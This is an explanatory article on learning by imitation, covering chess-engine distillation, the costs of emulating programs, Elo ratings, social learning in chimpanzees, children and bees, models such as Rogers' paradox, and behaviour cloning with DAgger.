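# Learning by imitation, and what it costs to emulate a capable program

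## What does it mean to gain an ability by copying?

Learning by imitation means acquiring a skill from a person, animal or machine that already has it. A child learns to use a tool by watching an adult, a robot learns movements from the operator who steers it, and engineers train small computer models on the output of larger ones. Psychologists, students of animal behaviour and computer scientists all study what passes from source to copier and what resources this takes, though their vocabularies only partly overlap. Some AI researchers think a system could reach a very high level of ability by reproducing what an existing strong program does, while others think this would take too many resources to be feasible in the cases that matter.

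Chess is a convenient example because strong programs exist and game results measure skill. Suppose a novice who knows only the rules wants to learn from Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Stockfish is the *teacher* and the novice is the *student*. The novice sets up a thousand positions and writes down Stockfish's move in each. These records of what the teacher did are called *demonstrations*. From them the novice hopes to extract a *policy*, a rule that gives a move, or the probability of each move, for every position, including those the novice never recorded.

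The student can also be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training sets the weights, and one run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish as the teacher and a network with 270 million weights as the student. In one version, they trained a network to predict the engine's chosen move, a method called *behaviour cloning*. For each position, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the engine's move. The penalty is zero if P is 1, about 0.7 if P is one half and about 4.6 if P is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. In another version, the network learned to predict the engine's estimate of the winning chances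 after each legal move, then played the move with the highest prediction. Both are forms of *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, using one forward pass for each. Before it gives an answer, it can write intermediate text and read it back. This text is called its *chain of thought*, and it allows a long calculation to extend over many passes.

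In *reinforcement learning*, the student acts and receives a score for the result, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely, without a teacher's move to copy. A novice who learns a game only from wins and losses is doing something similar. The method works only if the student sometimes succeeds, because when every attempt earns nothing, there is no basis for favouring one over another. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, wanted to train a small language model on chess puzzles this way, rewarding it only when its move matched the engine's. The model's accuracy began near zero, so they first trained it to copy worked examples, which let it succeed often enough to learn from its own results.

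### Four ways to use a strong source

The most obvious thing a novice can copy from an engine is its moves. Memorising them is not enough, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded. Ruoss and colleagues drew their training positions from 10 million games, yet only 14.7% of the positions in a fresh set of games had appeared among them, mostly from the first few moves. After the opening, the novice has to predict what the engine would do. This kind of prediction is *snapshot imitation*, which captures how the engine plays at one moment but not how it might get better.

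A novice might instead follow the engine's working, which is *step copying*. Tang and colleagues gave a large language model Stockfish's principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides, and told it to write an analysis as though the answer were still unknown. They then trained the small model on these explanations, each four to ten sentences long. It is unclear how much of the engine's working the explanations capture, because Stockfish finds its line by searching through many possible continuations, while the explanation is a plausible human route to the same move, written afterwards by a different system. Step copying can range from learning from a commentary on the answer to learning from a full record of the calculation.

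Another option is to copy the way the engine became strong. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself, 44 million in the version that Ruoss and colleagues tested. A student that copied this process, *imitation of learning*, would keep improving as the teacher would, though researchers dispute whether a network could learn such a process from records of it. Stockfish, by contrast, gained part of its strength by copying. Its developers trained its evaluation network on the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human rules of thumb.

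Finally, the novice can run the program, on a phone or, in principle, by carrying out its instructions with pencil and paper. The moves are identical to the engine's, and the novice need not understand any of them. Whether the novice has gained an ability depends on whether we consider the person alone or the person together with the program and the phone or paper. The combined system plays at the engine's strength, but the person alone is as weak as before. A chess coach would care about the person, while someone who needs good moves has reason to care only about the combined system and how long it takes.

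### Two senses of "emulation"

In computer science, *emulating* a program means running its steps to get its outputs. In psychology, emulation means reproducing a result without copying the method, which is close to the opposite. David Wood introduced this sense in 1988, and Michael Tomasello used it in 1990 to explain an earlier study in which apes watched a demonstrator get food with a tool. The apes had learned that the tool could get the food, and had then found their own way of using it. *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens*, a paper on prehistoric toolmaking, describes imitation as copying the process and emulation as copying the product. Calling the psychologists' sense *result copying* avoids confusion between the two.

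The computing sense goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing started with a human computer, a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper. A digital computer does the same job, with a memory in place of the book and paper. Turing then considered any machine that jumps from one definite state to another. Given a table of the machine's states and how each leads to the next, a digital computer can work out what the machine will do, and so can mimic it. One computer with enough storage, suitably programmed for each case, can therefore stand in for all such machines, "considerations of speed apart". Turing's result guarantees that a capable program can be copied this way, but the copy may be too slow to be useful. Turing later did the clerk's job himself when he played a game of chess by working out a program's moves on paper.

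### What there is to pay for

Someone has to discover a skill before it can be copied, but a student who copies it avoids that work. AlphaZero's 44 million games are an example of the work involved. The student instead needs examples, or answers to queries put to the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, which came to some 15 billion evaluations at a twentieth of a second each. On a single engine, this would have taken about 8,864 days, or 24 years. Training the network required further compute for 10 million weight updates, each based on 4,096 evaluations, so the network went through the whole collection between two and three times.

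All of this is done once, but the student needs compute for every move it plays. At the setting used for labelling, Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds for a typical position with some thirty legal moves. The network that predicts winning chances needs one forward pass per legal move, so about thirty, and the network trained by behaviour cloning needs only one. Much of the appeal of distillation is that, after a large initial computation, each move takes a fixed and modest amount of work.

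Emulation needs no examples or training if the student has the program itself, but the student must carry out the teacher's entire calculation at every decision. The number of steps the emulating system needs for each step of the original is called the *overhead*. With an overhead of a thousand, a calculation that takes the engine one second takes the student about 17 minutes.

### Measuring what the student gained

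Against these costs stands a gain in strength, and chess players measure strength by Elo ratings. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a beginner who knows the rules rates about 1000 and a serious low-level tournament player about 1800, according to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program trained by reinforcement learning. The grandmaster title requires 2500. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so a player's expected score in a game is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. The Elo formula predicts it from the ratings:

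expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus one's own. With equal ratings the formula gives 0.5, and every 400 points of advantage multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) traces the 400 to a wish for round numbers. Arpad Elo, who devised the system, wanted a 200-point advantage to mean a score of 75%, or odds of three to one. With 400 as the constant, a 200-point advantage gives odds of √10, about 3.16, or a score of 76%, which was close enough.

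A player rated 2500 facing one rated 3500 is roughly a new grandmaster against a top engine. With a gap of 1000 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.003 points a game. That is about three points in a thousand games, for instance from six draws.

That figure is an extrapolation. In FIDE's official table (2023), the weaker player's expected score is already .00 at any gap above 735 points, and when FIDE updates the rating of a player below 2650, it treats every gap over 400 as exactly 400. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong humans and nearly 100,000 between engines rated from 2,901 to 3,496. The formula was roughly accurate in both sets, with errors that grew with the gap. Human underdogs scored somewhat better than predicted, and engine underdogs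 somewhat worse. Human and engine ratings also come from largely separate pools of games, and *Giraffe* cautions that humans and engines had met too rarely in officially rated play to establish how the two sets of ratings relate. It is safe to say that the 2500 player would score almost nothing, but the figure is less reliable to the third decimal place.

Ratings also measure only relative skill. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million tournament games from the years around late 2020, when much stronger engines became freely available. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%, and stronger players typically draw more often, but the distribution of ratings hardly changed. They interpret this as a gain in skill at all levels, which leaves the differences between ratings unchanged. They had no data on who used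 an engine, so the link to learning from engines is inferred from timing. When a student copies a teacher, its rating measures how it does against particular opponents, so a claim that it has reached the teacher's level requires games in a common pool.

### Exact imitation and equal skill

Matching an engine's results is a different task from passing for the engine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that exact imitation generally requires more than superior ability. In his view, it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar could not tell from Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Japanese master, than to build one that would beat him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitation requires all of the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own. Turing had similarly observed in 1950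 that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

Eli, a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's argument, explained why copying a player exactly cannot be easier than matching that player's skill. There are many ways to be as skilled as a given player, but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from that player. Any policy that makes exactly the same moves as the player also scores as well, but many other policies score as well with different moves.

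The argument is strongest when a copy has to be exact to serve its purpose. Yudkowsky was criticising *capability amplification*, a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, to train an AI to imitate a person at work for a day, let many copies cooperate on questions too hard for one, train a new AI to imitate the group, and repeat the process. As Yudkowsky saw it, the plan was attractive because a perfect copy of a decent person would also be decent. No test of skill could confirm that a copy was decent, and one that was merely good enough to fool an examiner might differ from the person in ways the examiner could not detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that the plan relied on other safeguards. Exactness also matters in more ordinary cases, such as the Maia programs that Tang and colleagues mention. These programs are meant to predict the moves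 that human players make, so choosing a better move than the human's is an error.

A student that only needs to score well doesn't have to copy every choice its teacher makes. When two moves are equally good, behaviour cloning still penalises the student for choosing the one that the teacher did not. Ruoss and colleagues settled such ties arbitrarily when they recorded the engine's best moves, so a perfect imitator would have to reproduce those arbitrary choices. A student that predicts the winning chances of each move can pick either of the tied moves without penalty. Real mistakes still matter, because a student that agrees with the engine on 95 moves in a hundred may lose every game if the other five are blunders.

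This also doesn't mean that a student should ignore the teacher's exact moves. Yudkowsky compares how demanding each target is, and we can infer little from that about how a learner reaches it. A novice with no demonstrations may have no practical way to find a strong policy. A notebook of the engine's moves gives the novice one to imitate, and roughly approximating it may be the easiest way available to play well. In the calculator example, a person with pencil, paper and the rules of arithmetic can reproduce the calculator's answers digit for digit. Exact outputs are hard to predict from examples, but anyone who has the procedure and enough time to carry it out can produce them.

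## When do people and animals gain a skill by watching others?

Someone who watches an expert sees the movements and their result, but not the reasons for each movement or how it feels to make it. Experiments with animals, children and adults have tried to distinguish copying the movements from copying the result, and to find out how much skill a learner can gain from each.

### Copying actions and copying results

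In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had a human demonstrator use a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top of the box and poked the stick into the hole beneath. This didn't help, because a barrier separated the hole from the reward. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and pulled the reward out with the stick. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let an observer see the stick hit the barrier.

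Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four took part. Each watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two. Half started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one, and then they switched. Horner and Whiten counted how often each participant put the stick into the useless top hole, as a percentage of all insertions. The medians were:

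| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step of poking into the top hole, then mostly stopped once they could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box rarely used the top hole, even after switching to the opaque one. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, so they probably knew enough about tools to recognise that poking a barrier was pointless. The children kept using the top hole whether or not they could see inside.

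Psychologists call this copying of plainly useless actions *overimitation*. The experimenter had told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room, so they were not simply performing for an onlooker. However, children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, and the children in the main study may still have believed this after the experimenter left. Horner and Whiten also suspect that the children thought the useless actions were intentional because they had seen them three times. In an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a useless action, and three-year-olds left it out. Overimitation wastes effort on a transparent box, but a learner who cannot tell which steps matter is safer copying them all, as the chimpanzees did when the box was opaque.

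It is less clear that the chimpanzees copied anyone's movements. An observer who sees a stick enter a hole can reproduce that result without attending to the demonstrator's body. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, therefore used demonstrations in which no object moved. Working at the same sanctuary, they trained a dominant male, Mawa, to perform a particular action towards a motionless apparatus or a person, and rewarded him with food while others watched. The observers could earn food by doing the same. When the action was one that chimpanzees already performed, all but one of the observers failed to copy it. The exception then failed to copy a new action in several different settings. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) similarly found that chimpanzees mainly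 reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions. These failures might reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability, but they suggest that untrained chimpanzees learn far more from what happens to objects than from body movements alone.

### Skills that nobody finds alone

Neighbouring groups of wild chimpanzees have different techniques, such as cracking nuts with stones, which is puzzling if apes rarely copy actions. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, argue that each ape invents the technique for itself. The *zone of latent solutions* is the set of behaviours that members of a species can each invent under suitable conditions, without seeing another do it. Other animals still have an influence, because a chimpanzee that feeds among nut-crackers spends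 time near stones and opened nuts and so is more likely to invent the technique. Nut-cracking can therefore spread through a group without being copied.

Similar behaviour among neighbours is weak evidence that they copied one another. Tennie and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the children's game in which players whisper a sentence along a line. In the usual game, each player copies the last, and errors soon make the sentence unrecognisable. In the variant, each player only taps the next on the shoulder, and a helper whispers the original sentence to the player who was tapped. The sentence stays nearly the same all along the line, although no player has passed it on. Tennie and colleagues also point out that some captive apes and monkeys have begun to crack nuts without watching anyone do it, and that chimpanzee nut-cracking tools from 4,300 years ago match today's, whereas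 repeated copying should have introduced changes. They concede that stability is not decisive, since a technique already close to the best available might stay the same even if each generation copied it.

The theory predicts that apes cannot learn from one another a technique outside their zone. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a peanut vending machine in each enclosure. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and let the drawer slide back. About 75 balls lay nearby. In three months no chimpanzee operated the machine, although both groups wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off once. The machines stayed for another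 eight months, and the keepers, who checked them irregularly, never found a ball inside.

The researchers next trained one adult female from each group, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes, and let her use the machine in front of the others. Over two months and 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 chimpanzees learned the technique, each after watching at least nine successes from close by. Rachel learned after nine and later operated the machine 926 times, whereas Renate watched 406 successes and never managed one. The order in which the animals learned also matched who had watched whom. The statistical model estimated that between 18.5% and 100% of the learning came through other chimpanzees, which supports an effect of watching but leaves its size very uncertain.

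Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box that took two steps to open. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, then push a red tab to turn the lid and reach the sugar solution underneath. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36, 36 and 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Bees being trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, and training took about two days per bee. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside trained demonstrators for at most 13.3 hours each. Five of them learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

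The way the demonstrator opened the box seems to have mattered. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew around, and then pushed the red one, and none of the five bees paired with them learned. Other demonstrators squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, and five of the ten bees paired with them learned. Successful observers also tended to spend longer following close behind the demonstrator while it opened the box, about 35 seconds a session compared with 16 for the others, though with so few bees the difference was not statistically significant. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following a squeezing demonstrator makes the same movement and reaches the sugar, so it can connect the movement with the reward without having to translate an action it sees into its own.

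The bees apparently used ordinary association to learn something no bee could invent, with another bee leading them through the right experience. This casts doubt on the usual reasoning about apes, in which both sides tend to treat such learning as a sign that the learner copied a technique. The chimpanzees may also have learned in an easier way than copying. Pulling a drawer and putting a ball in a hole may each be within their normal abilities, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether observers copied the technique or learned only which objects mattered and where they went. The setup also changed between the two phases. The machine stood in the enclosure at first, but for the demonstrations it was attached to the mesh of the indoor building, and an experimenter handed out the food. A third group with the new setup and no trained demonstrator would have shown whether the change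 made the task easier.

The result still counts against the strict claim that apes never learn from each other what they fail to find alone. Three months of failure show that the technique is hard to invent, and demonstrations seem to have helped. It is uncertain how far this extends. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023), four chimpanzees that had failed to make sharp stone flakes in six hours on their own also failed under six kinds of social learning, some with full demonstrations by humans. Four animals are too few for a firm conclusion about the species, but striking a flake from a stone requires control over force and angle, which an observer cannot see.

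### Practice after watching

Songbirds show most clearly that a learner needs feedback on its own attempts as well as a model to copy. A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song in its first months and begins to practise much later, starting with quiet, rambling sounds. In 1965 the biologist Masakazu Konishi reported that when he deafened young sparrows that had heard adult song but had not yet practised it, they grew up to sing highly abnormal songs. Birds he deafened after their song had settled kept singing it more or less normally.

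The young birds remembered the tutor's song and had working vocal muscles, but they could not compare their own attempts with that memory. A bird doesn't learn which muscle movements produce a song by hearing it, so it has to find them by trial and error. It uses the remembered song as a target and listens to itself to judge how close it has come. In machine learning terms, the demonstration sets the standard for scoring attempts, and the bird then learns much as in reinforcement learning.

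People can overlook the gap between knowing what a skill looks like and being able to perform it. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reported six experiments with 2,225 people. The more often participants watched a video of someone performing a skill, the more confident they became that they could do it too. Yet those who had watched many times did no better at throwing darts, doing the moonwalk or playing an online game than those who had watched little. Repeated viewing did help people keep track of which steps to take, but they could not learn how the steps felt by watching. In the last experiment, people watched a juggler and then held the juggling pins without throwing them. Even this reduced their sense of having improved.

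Beginners who are taught to make a stone handaxe don't have to invent it, but they still have to spend many hours practising and breaking stone. Justin Pargeter, Nada Khreisheh and Dietrich Stout (2019) taught 26 beginners to make handaxes like those people made several hundred thousand years ago. The beginners had a skilled instructor and up to 90 hours of training over several months. Their handaxes improved, but on the whole still fell short of an experienced toolmaker's.

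### Chains of learners

In these experiments, the demonstrator already had the full skill. *Transmission chains* test whether a skill can improve as it passes between people who are all beginners. One person attempts a task, the next learns something from that attempt before trying it, and so on. The experimenter controls what each person can learn from the one before.

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, gave 190 people the task of building a basket to carry as much rice as possible. Each had five minutes and 13 kinds of everyday material. Ten people worked alone and built six baskets each. The other 180 formed chains of six, ten chains for each of three conditions:

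- In the result-copying chains, people could examine earlier baskets and learned how much rice each had carried, but never saw anyone build.
- In the imitation chains, people watched others build, but did not learn how well the baskets had performed.
- In the teaching chains, people who had already built and tested a basket advised the next builder, without touching the materials.

Baskets improved in all four conditions, and the weight they carried did not differ significantly between conditions. Result copying was therefore enough for progress, although many theorists had held that imitation or teaching was necessary. With only ten chains per condition, a moderate advantage for one method could have gone unnoticed. Teaching did produce sturdier baskets. After the first builder in each chain, only one of 50 baskets broke in the teaching chains, compared with 14 in the result-copying chains,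 ten in the imitation chains and 15 among people working alone. Teaching chains also made six of the ten best final baskets.

The last person in a chain was building their first basket, yet it carried about as much rice as the sixth basket of someone working alone, so information from the others had saved them roughly five attempts. When people knew that the previous basket had performed badly, they tried to improve on it by changing more of the materials.

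Zwirner and Thornton's review of earlier experiments suggests that the value of watching others depends on the task. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found that paper planes flew further along a chain whether people imitated, received teaching or only saw earlier planes. People can see most of how a plane was folded by looking at it, and most have made one before. In an experiment with weight-bearing devices made of clay and reeds, people who imitated the building process improved and those who copied only the finished devices did not, but the second group did not know how well the earlier devices had worked. Stone toolmaking was harder still, and in chains that began with an expert, spoken teaching improved beginners' performance, while watching the process or examining the products did not. Teaching slowed the decline in skill along the chain but did not prevent it.

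Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, had participants tie knots of varying difficulty. Some participants saw only the finished knot, some saw the stages of tying it, and some could interact with an experienced partner. Interacting with a partner made a difference only for the most complex knots, where it helped more than seeing the stages did. Seeing the steps was therefore not always enough. A partner can notice and respond when a learner misreads a step or fails to carry it out.

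### Imitating a choice or inferring its purpose

Imitation, or repeating what someone did, also seems to take less thought than result copying, which requires working out what they wanted and planning one's own way to get it. If so, people might save result copying for when a good decision is worth more. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, tested this on 226 people with a fishing game.

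The game had three boats and three kinds of fish. Each boat usually caught one kind and occasionally another, and players knew the odds. Only one kind of fish was valuable at a time, and the valuable kind changed every six or seven game days. Players did not know which kind was valuable, but they could watch a mentor who knew and always chose the better of the two boats available that day.

Suppose that on the first day the mentor takes a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only alternative has no chance. On the second day an 80% boat is available, and the mentor takes it. On the third day the mentor has the same choice as on the first and takes the 20% boat again. The player must then choose between the 20% and 80% boats. A player who imitates will pick the 20% boat, which the mentor chose most recently and most often, but one who considers the mentor's goal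 can work out which fish is valuable and pick the 80% boat.

In these test choices, people picked the boat that matched the mentor's goal 62% of the time on average. Across the whole game, a mixture of inferring goals and repeating the mentor's last choice predicted behaviour best. The valuable fish was worth ten times as much in half of the rounds, but this made no detectable difference to how people chose. Levy and colleagues suggest that inferring the goal may have been so easy that players had little reason to avoid it, because they already knew what each boat was likely to catch. So the result doesn't show that people ignore how much effort thinking takes. It does count against the assumption that people always default to imitation because it takes less effort, since most choices reflected the mentor's goal even when the reward was small.

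### When does copying pay?

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a simple model in which a population gains nothing from having members who copy others, even though copying is easier than learning alone. This result is known as *Rogers' paradox*.

Suppose that one behaviour suits the current environment and gives a benefit of 1, while any other gives none. Someone who learns alone always finds the right behaviour but loses 0.3 by learning, which leaves 0.7. A copier loses nothing by learning and adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Between generations there is a 0.1 chance that the environment changes and makes every old behaviour wrong.

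Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the chance that a copier has the right behaviour. A copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same, which has a probability of 0.9, and the person copied was right. That person either learned alone, with probability 1 − p, and was certainly right, or was another copier, with probability p, and was right with probability q. So

q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + p × q]

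which gives

q = 0.9 × (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9 × p)

A copier's average payoff is q. When copiers are rare, q is close to 0.9, which is higher than 0.7, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old, and q falls. If everyone copied, q would be zero in the long run, because nobody would discover the right behaviour after a change. The population settles where the two ways of learning have the same average payoff, at q = 0.7. Substituting this into the formula gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.9p) = 0.9 × (1 − p), or 0.27p = 0.2, so p is about 0.74.

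Copiers make up about 74% of this population, and everyone earns 0.7 on average, the same as if nobody copied. Copying spreads because it benefits the copier, but each additional copier makes the available information slightly worse for the others, until copying no longer has any advantage.

In the model, copiers cannot tell when a copied behaviour has failed. Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda (2007) considered a learner who copies first, tries out the behaviour and learns alone only if it doesn't work, a strategy they called *critical social learning*. If trying the behaviour out doesn't lower the payoff, this learner gets 1 when the copied behaviour is right, which has probability q, and 0.7 otherwise. The average is 0.7 + 0.3q, which is better than learning alone whenever q is above zero. If everyone learns this way, everyone ends up with the right behaviour in each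 generation, so q is 0.9 and the average payoff rises to 0.97. The population then gains from copying as long as each trial lowers the payoff by less than 0.27.

### Two tournaments

Rogers' copiers also choose whom to copy at random, and the individuals they copy have only one behaviour to show. In *Why Copy Others?*, Luke Rendell and colleagues (2010) studied a richer situation through a computer tournament with 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for simulated individuals, who had 100 possible behaviours whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round, an individual could try to discover a behaviour, observe someone else's, or use one it already knew. Individuals earned payoffs only by using a behaviour, and those that earned more left more offspring.

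Entries that learned mainly by observing did best. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely this way and gave less weight to older information. Rendell and colleagues explained that individuals tended to use the most rewarding behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already filtered. An individual who explored alone got a random behaviour, usually one that brought little reward. Copying can therefore work well even for an observer with no skill in choosing whom to copy, as long as those being copied choose well among the behaviours they know.

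In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) ran a second tournament, with 51 entries, that let individuals improve behaviours, which the 2010 tournament had not allowed. An individual could spend a round refining a behaviour it knew, which raised that behaviour's payoff by a smaller amount each time. Anyone who observed the refined behaviour got the improvements too. About ten refinements could raise a behaviour's payoff above that of the best unrefined one, but they took about a fifth of the average 50-round lifetime, and the refiner received no payoff during those rounds.

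The outcome resembled Rogers' paradox. Everyone did better in a population with highly refined behaviours, but entries that refined more tended to score worse, because others could copy the improvements without doing any refining themselves. The four best entries refined only when existing behaviours were poor and there was much to gain, and the winner stopped when it estimated that refinement around it was already high. A very simple rule, to observe once and then use that behaviour for life, did badly in unrefined populations. It could invade a highly refined population of sophisticated refiners, though, because almost any behaviour an individual saw there was better than what it could find alone.

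Miu and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain overimitation. People live among tools and customs that many generations have improved, so these may be worth copying without asking what each part is for. The simulation favours this conclusion more than real life would, because a change in the environment altered only a behaviour's basic payoff and left all its refinements intact. In Rogers' model, a change makes old knowledge worthless. Blind copying is safest where accumulated improvements stay useful, and it still depends on someone having made those improvements.

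### Choosing whom to copy

In both tournaments, most of the filtering happened before the copier looked. Learners can also do some of it themselves by watching people more successful than they are. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022) tested how much this matters. Participants, in three groups of 40, designed arrowheads on a computer, and each design received a score of up to 1,000. They had 30 attempts in each of three rounds. From the second round on, one group could look at designs better than their own, another could look only at worse designs, and the third saw nobody else's.

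In the second round, people who saw better designs averaged 822 points. Those who saw worse designs averaged 638, hardly more than the 626 of those who worked alone, and in the third round they had no advantage over people who worked alone. Both groups spent equally long looking at the designs they were shown, so the difference wasn't due to the second group ignoring them. The worse designs also contained useful information. In simulations, simple programs that changed their designs in the direction opposite to the failures could do better than programs that learned alone. People seem to be much better at following a good example than at learning from a bad one, so they lose much of the benefit of watching others when they choose a poor model.

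The computer in this experiment told people whose designs were better, but learners usually have to judge for themselves. Children can do this to some extent. *It's not who you know* (Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal, 2026) reviews earlier research in which children who saw a majority perform a useless action considered how efficient the majority's method was rather than copying it blindly. In their own study, Rawlings and colleagues gave 256 children aged seven to eleven a puzzle box and asked whether they wanted to watch someone first or try it alone. The number of friends a child had in class predicted neither this choice nor how closely the child copied. But the demonstrator was an adult experimenter, so the study does not show whether children learn more from classmates they trust.

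What a learner needs besides a good model depends on how much of the skill is visible. A learner can see how a paper plane or a simple basket was made by looking at it, so copying the finished object can be enough if the learner also knows how well it worked. It is hard to see how a complex knot was tied, so the learner needs access to the steps and may need a partner who corrects mistakes. Much of the skill in birdsong, darts or making stone tools is controlling one's own movements, so the learner has to practise and find out how each attempt went, however good the demonstration was.

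## How does a machine learn from demonstrations, and how many does it need?

Unlike a person watching a toolmaker, a robot can store every motor command its operator gives, along with its camera images. But these records don't include what the operator would have done in situations that never came up, and this gap causes much of the difficulty of learning from demonstrations.

### Behaviour cloning step by step

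Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used the racing game Super Tux Kart, in which the kart moved at a fixed speed and the student only had to steer. Behaviour cloning worked as follows:

1. A human player drives, and the computer stores pairs of a screen image and a joystick position between −1 and 1. One lap gives about 1,000 pairs.
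2. The researchers choose a class of policies. Here, each policy shrinks the image to 25 by 19 pixels, multiplies each of the 1,425 colour values by a weight and adds up the results to get a steering value.
3. For each pair, the computer calculates a loss, the squared difference between the policy's steering and the player's.
4. Training finds the weights with the lowest average loss.
5. The student drives alone, turning each new image into a steering value.

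When the teacher chooses from a list of actions, as in chess, the usual loss is the −log P penalty described earlier, summed over every step of every demonstration.

### How one mistake leads to others

The track in the kart test floats in space, and the cloned policy kept falling off it. More laps by the human player did not help, because the laps were all very similar and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. A cloned policy always makes small errors, so the kart drifts. As it drifts, the image looks less and less like the training data, and the steering tends to get worse. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Dean Pomerleau noticed the problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver who never strayed far from the road.

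*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much damage compounding errors can do. Suppose a task has T steps and the student can lose up to one point at each. Let e₁ be the student's error rate at the first step, meaning the chance that it acts differently from the teacher in the situations the teacher meets at that step. Let e₂ be the error rate at the second step, and so on, and let e be the average error rate over all T steps.

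Until the student makes a mistake, it is in a situation that the teacher would also have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it loses a point at every remaining step, which is at most T points. Adding this up over all the steps gives

expected loss ≤ T × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T × Te = T²e

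because the error rates average e and so add up to Te. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 points, the whole episode. If errors did not compound, each mistake would cost one point and the student would lose about 100 × 0.01 = 1.

The student loses everything only if its errors all fall at the start. A student that always gets the first step wrong, and would get the other 99 right, has an average error rate of 1% but may never get back on course. If the chance of a mistake is 1% at every step and the student never recovers, it loses about 37 points on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a student that continues a sequence using its own last output as a guide. The formula gives about 29 mistakes with the same numbers. Both losses are smaller than 100 but far more than one.

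### Asking the teacher about the student's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting demonstrations in the situations that the student gets itself into. Their algorithm is called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the teacher doing the task and train a policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of them.
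4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in a final test.

This is on-policy training, which engineers call on-policy distillation when they use the same idea on language models. In the kart game, with one lap per round, the student almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

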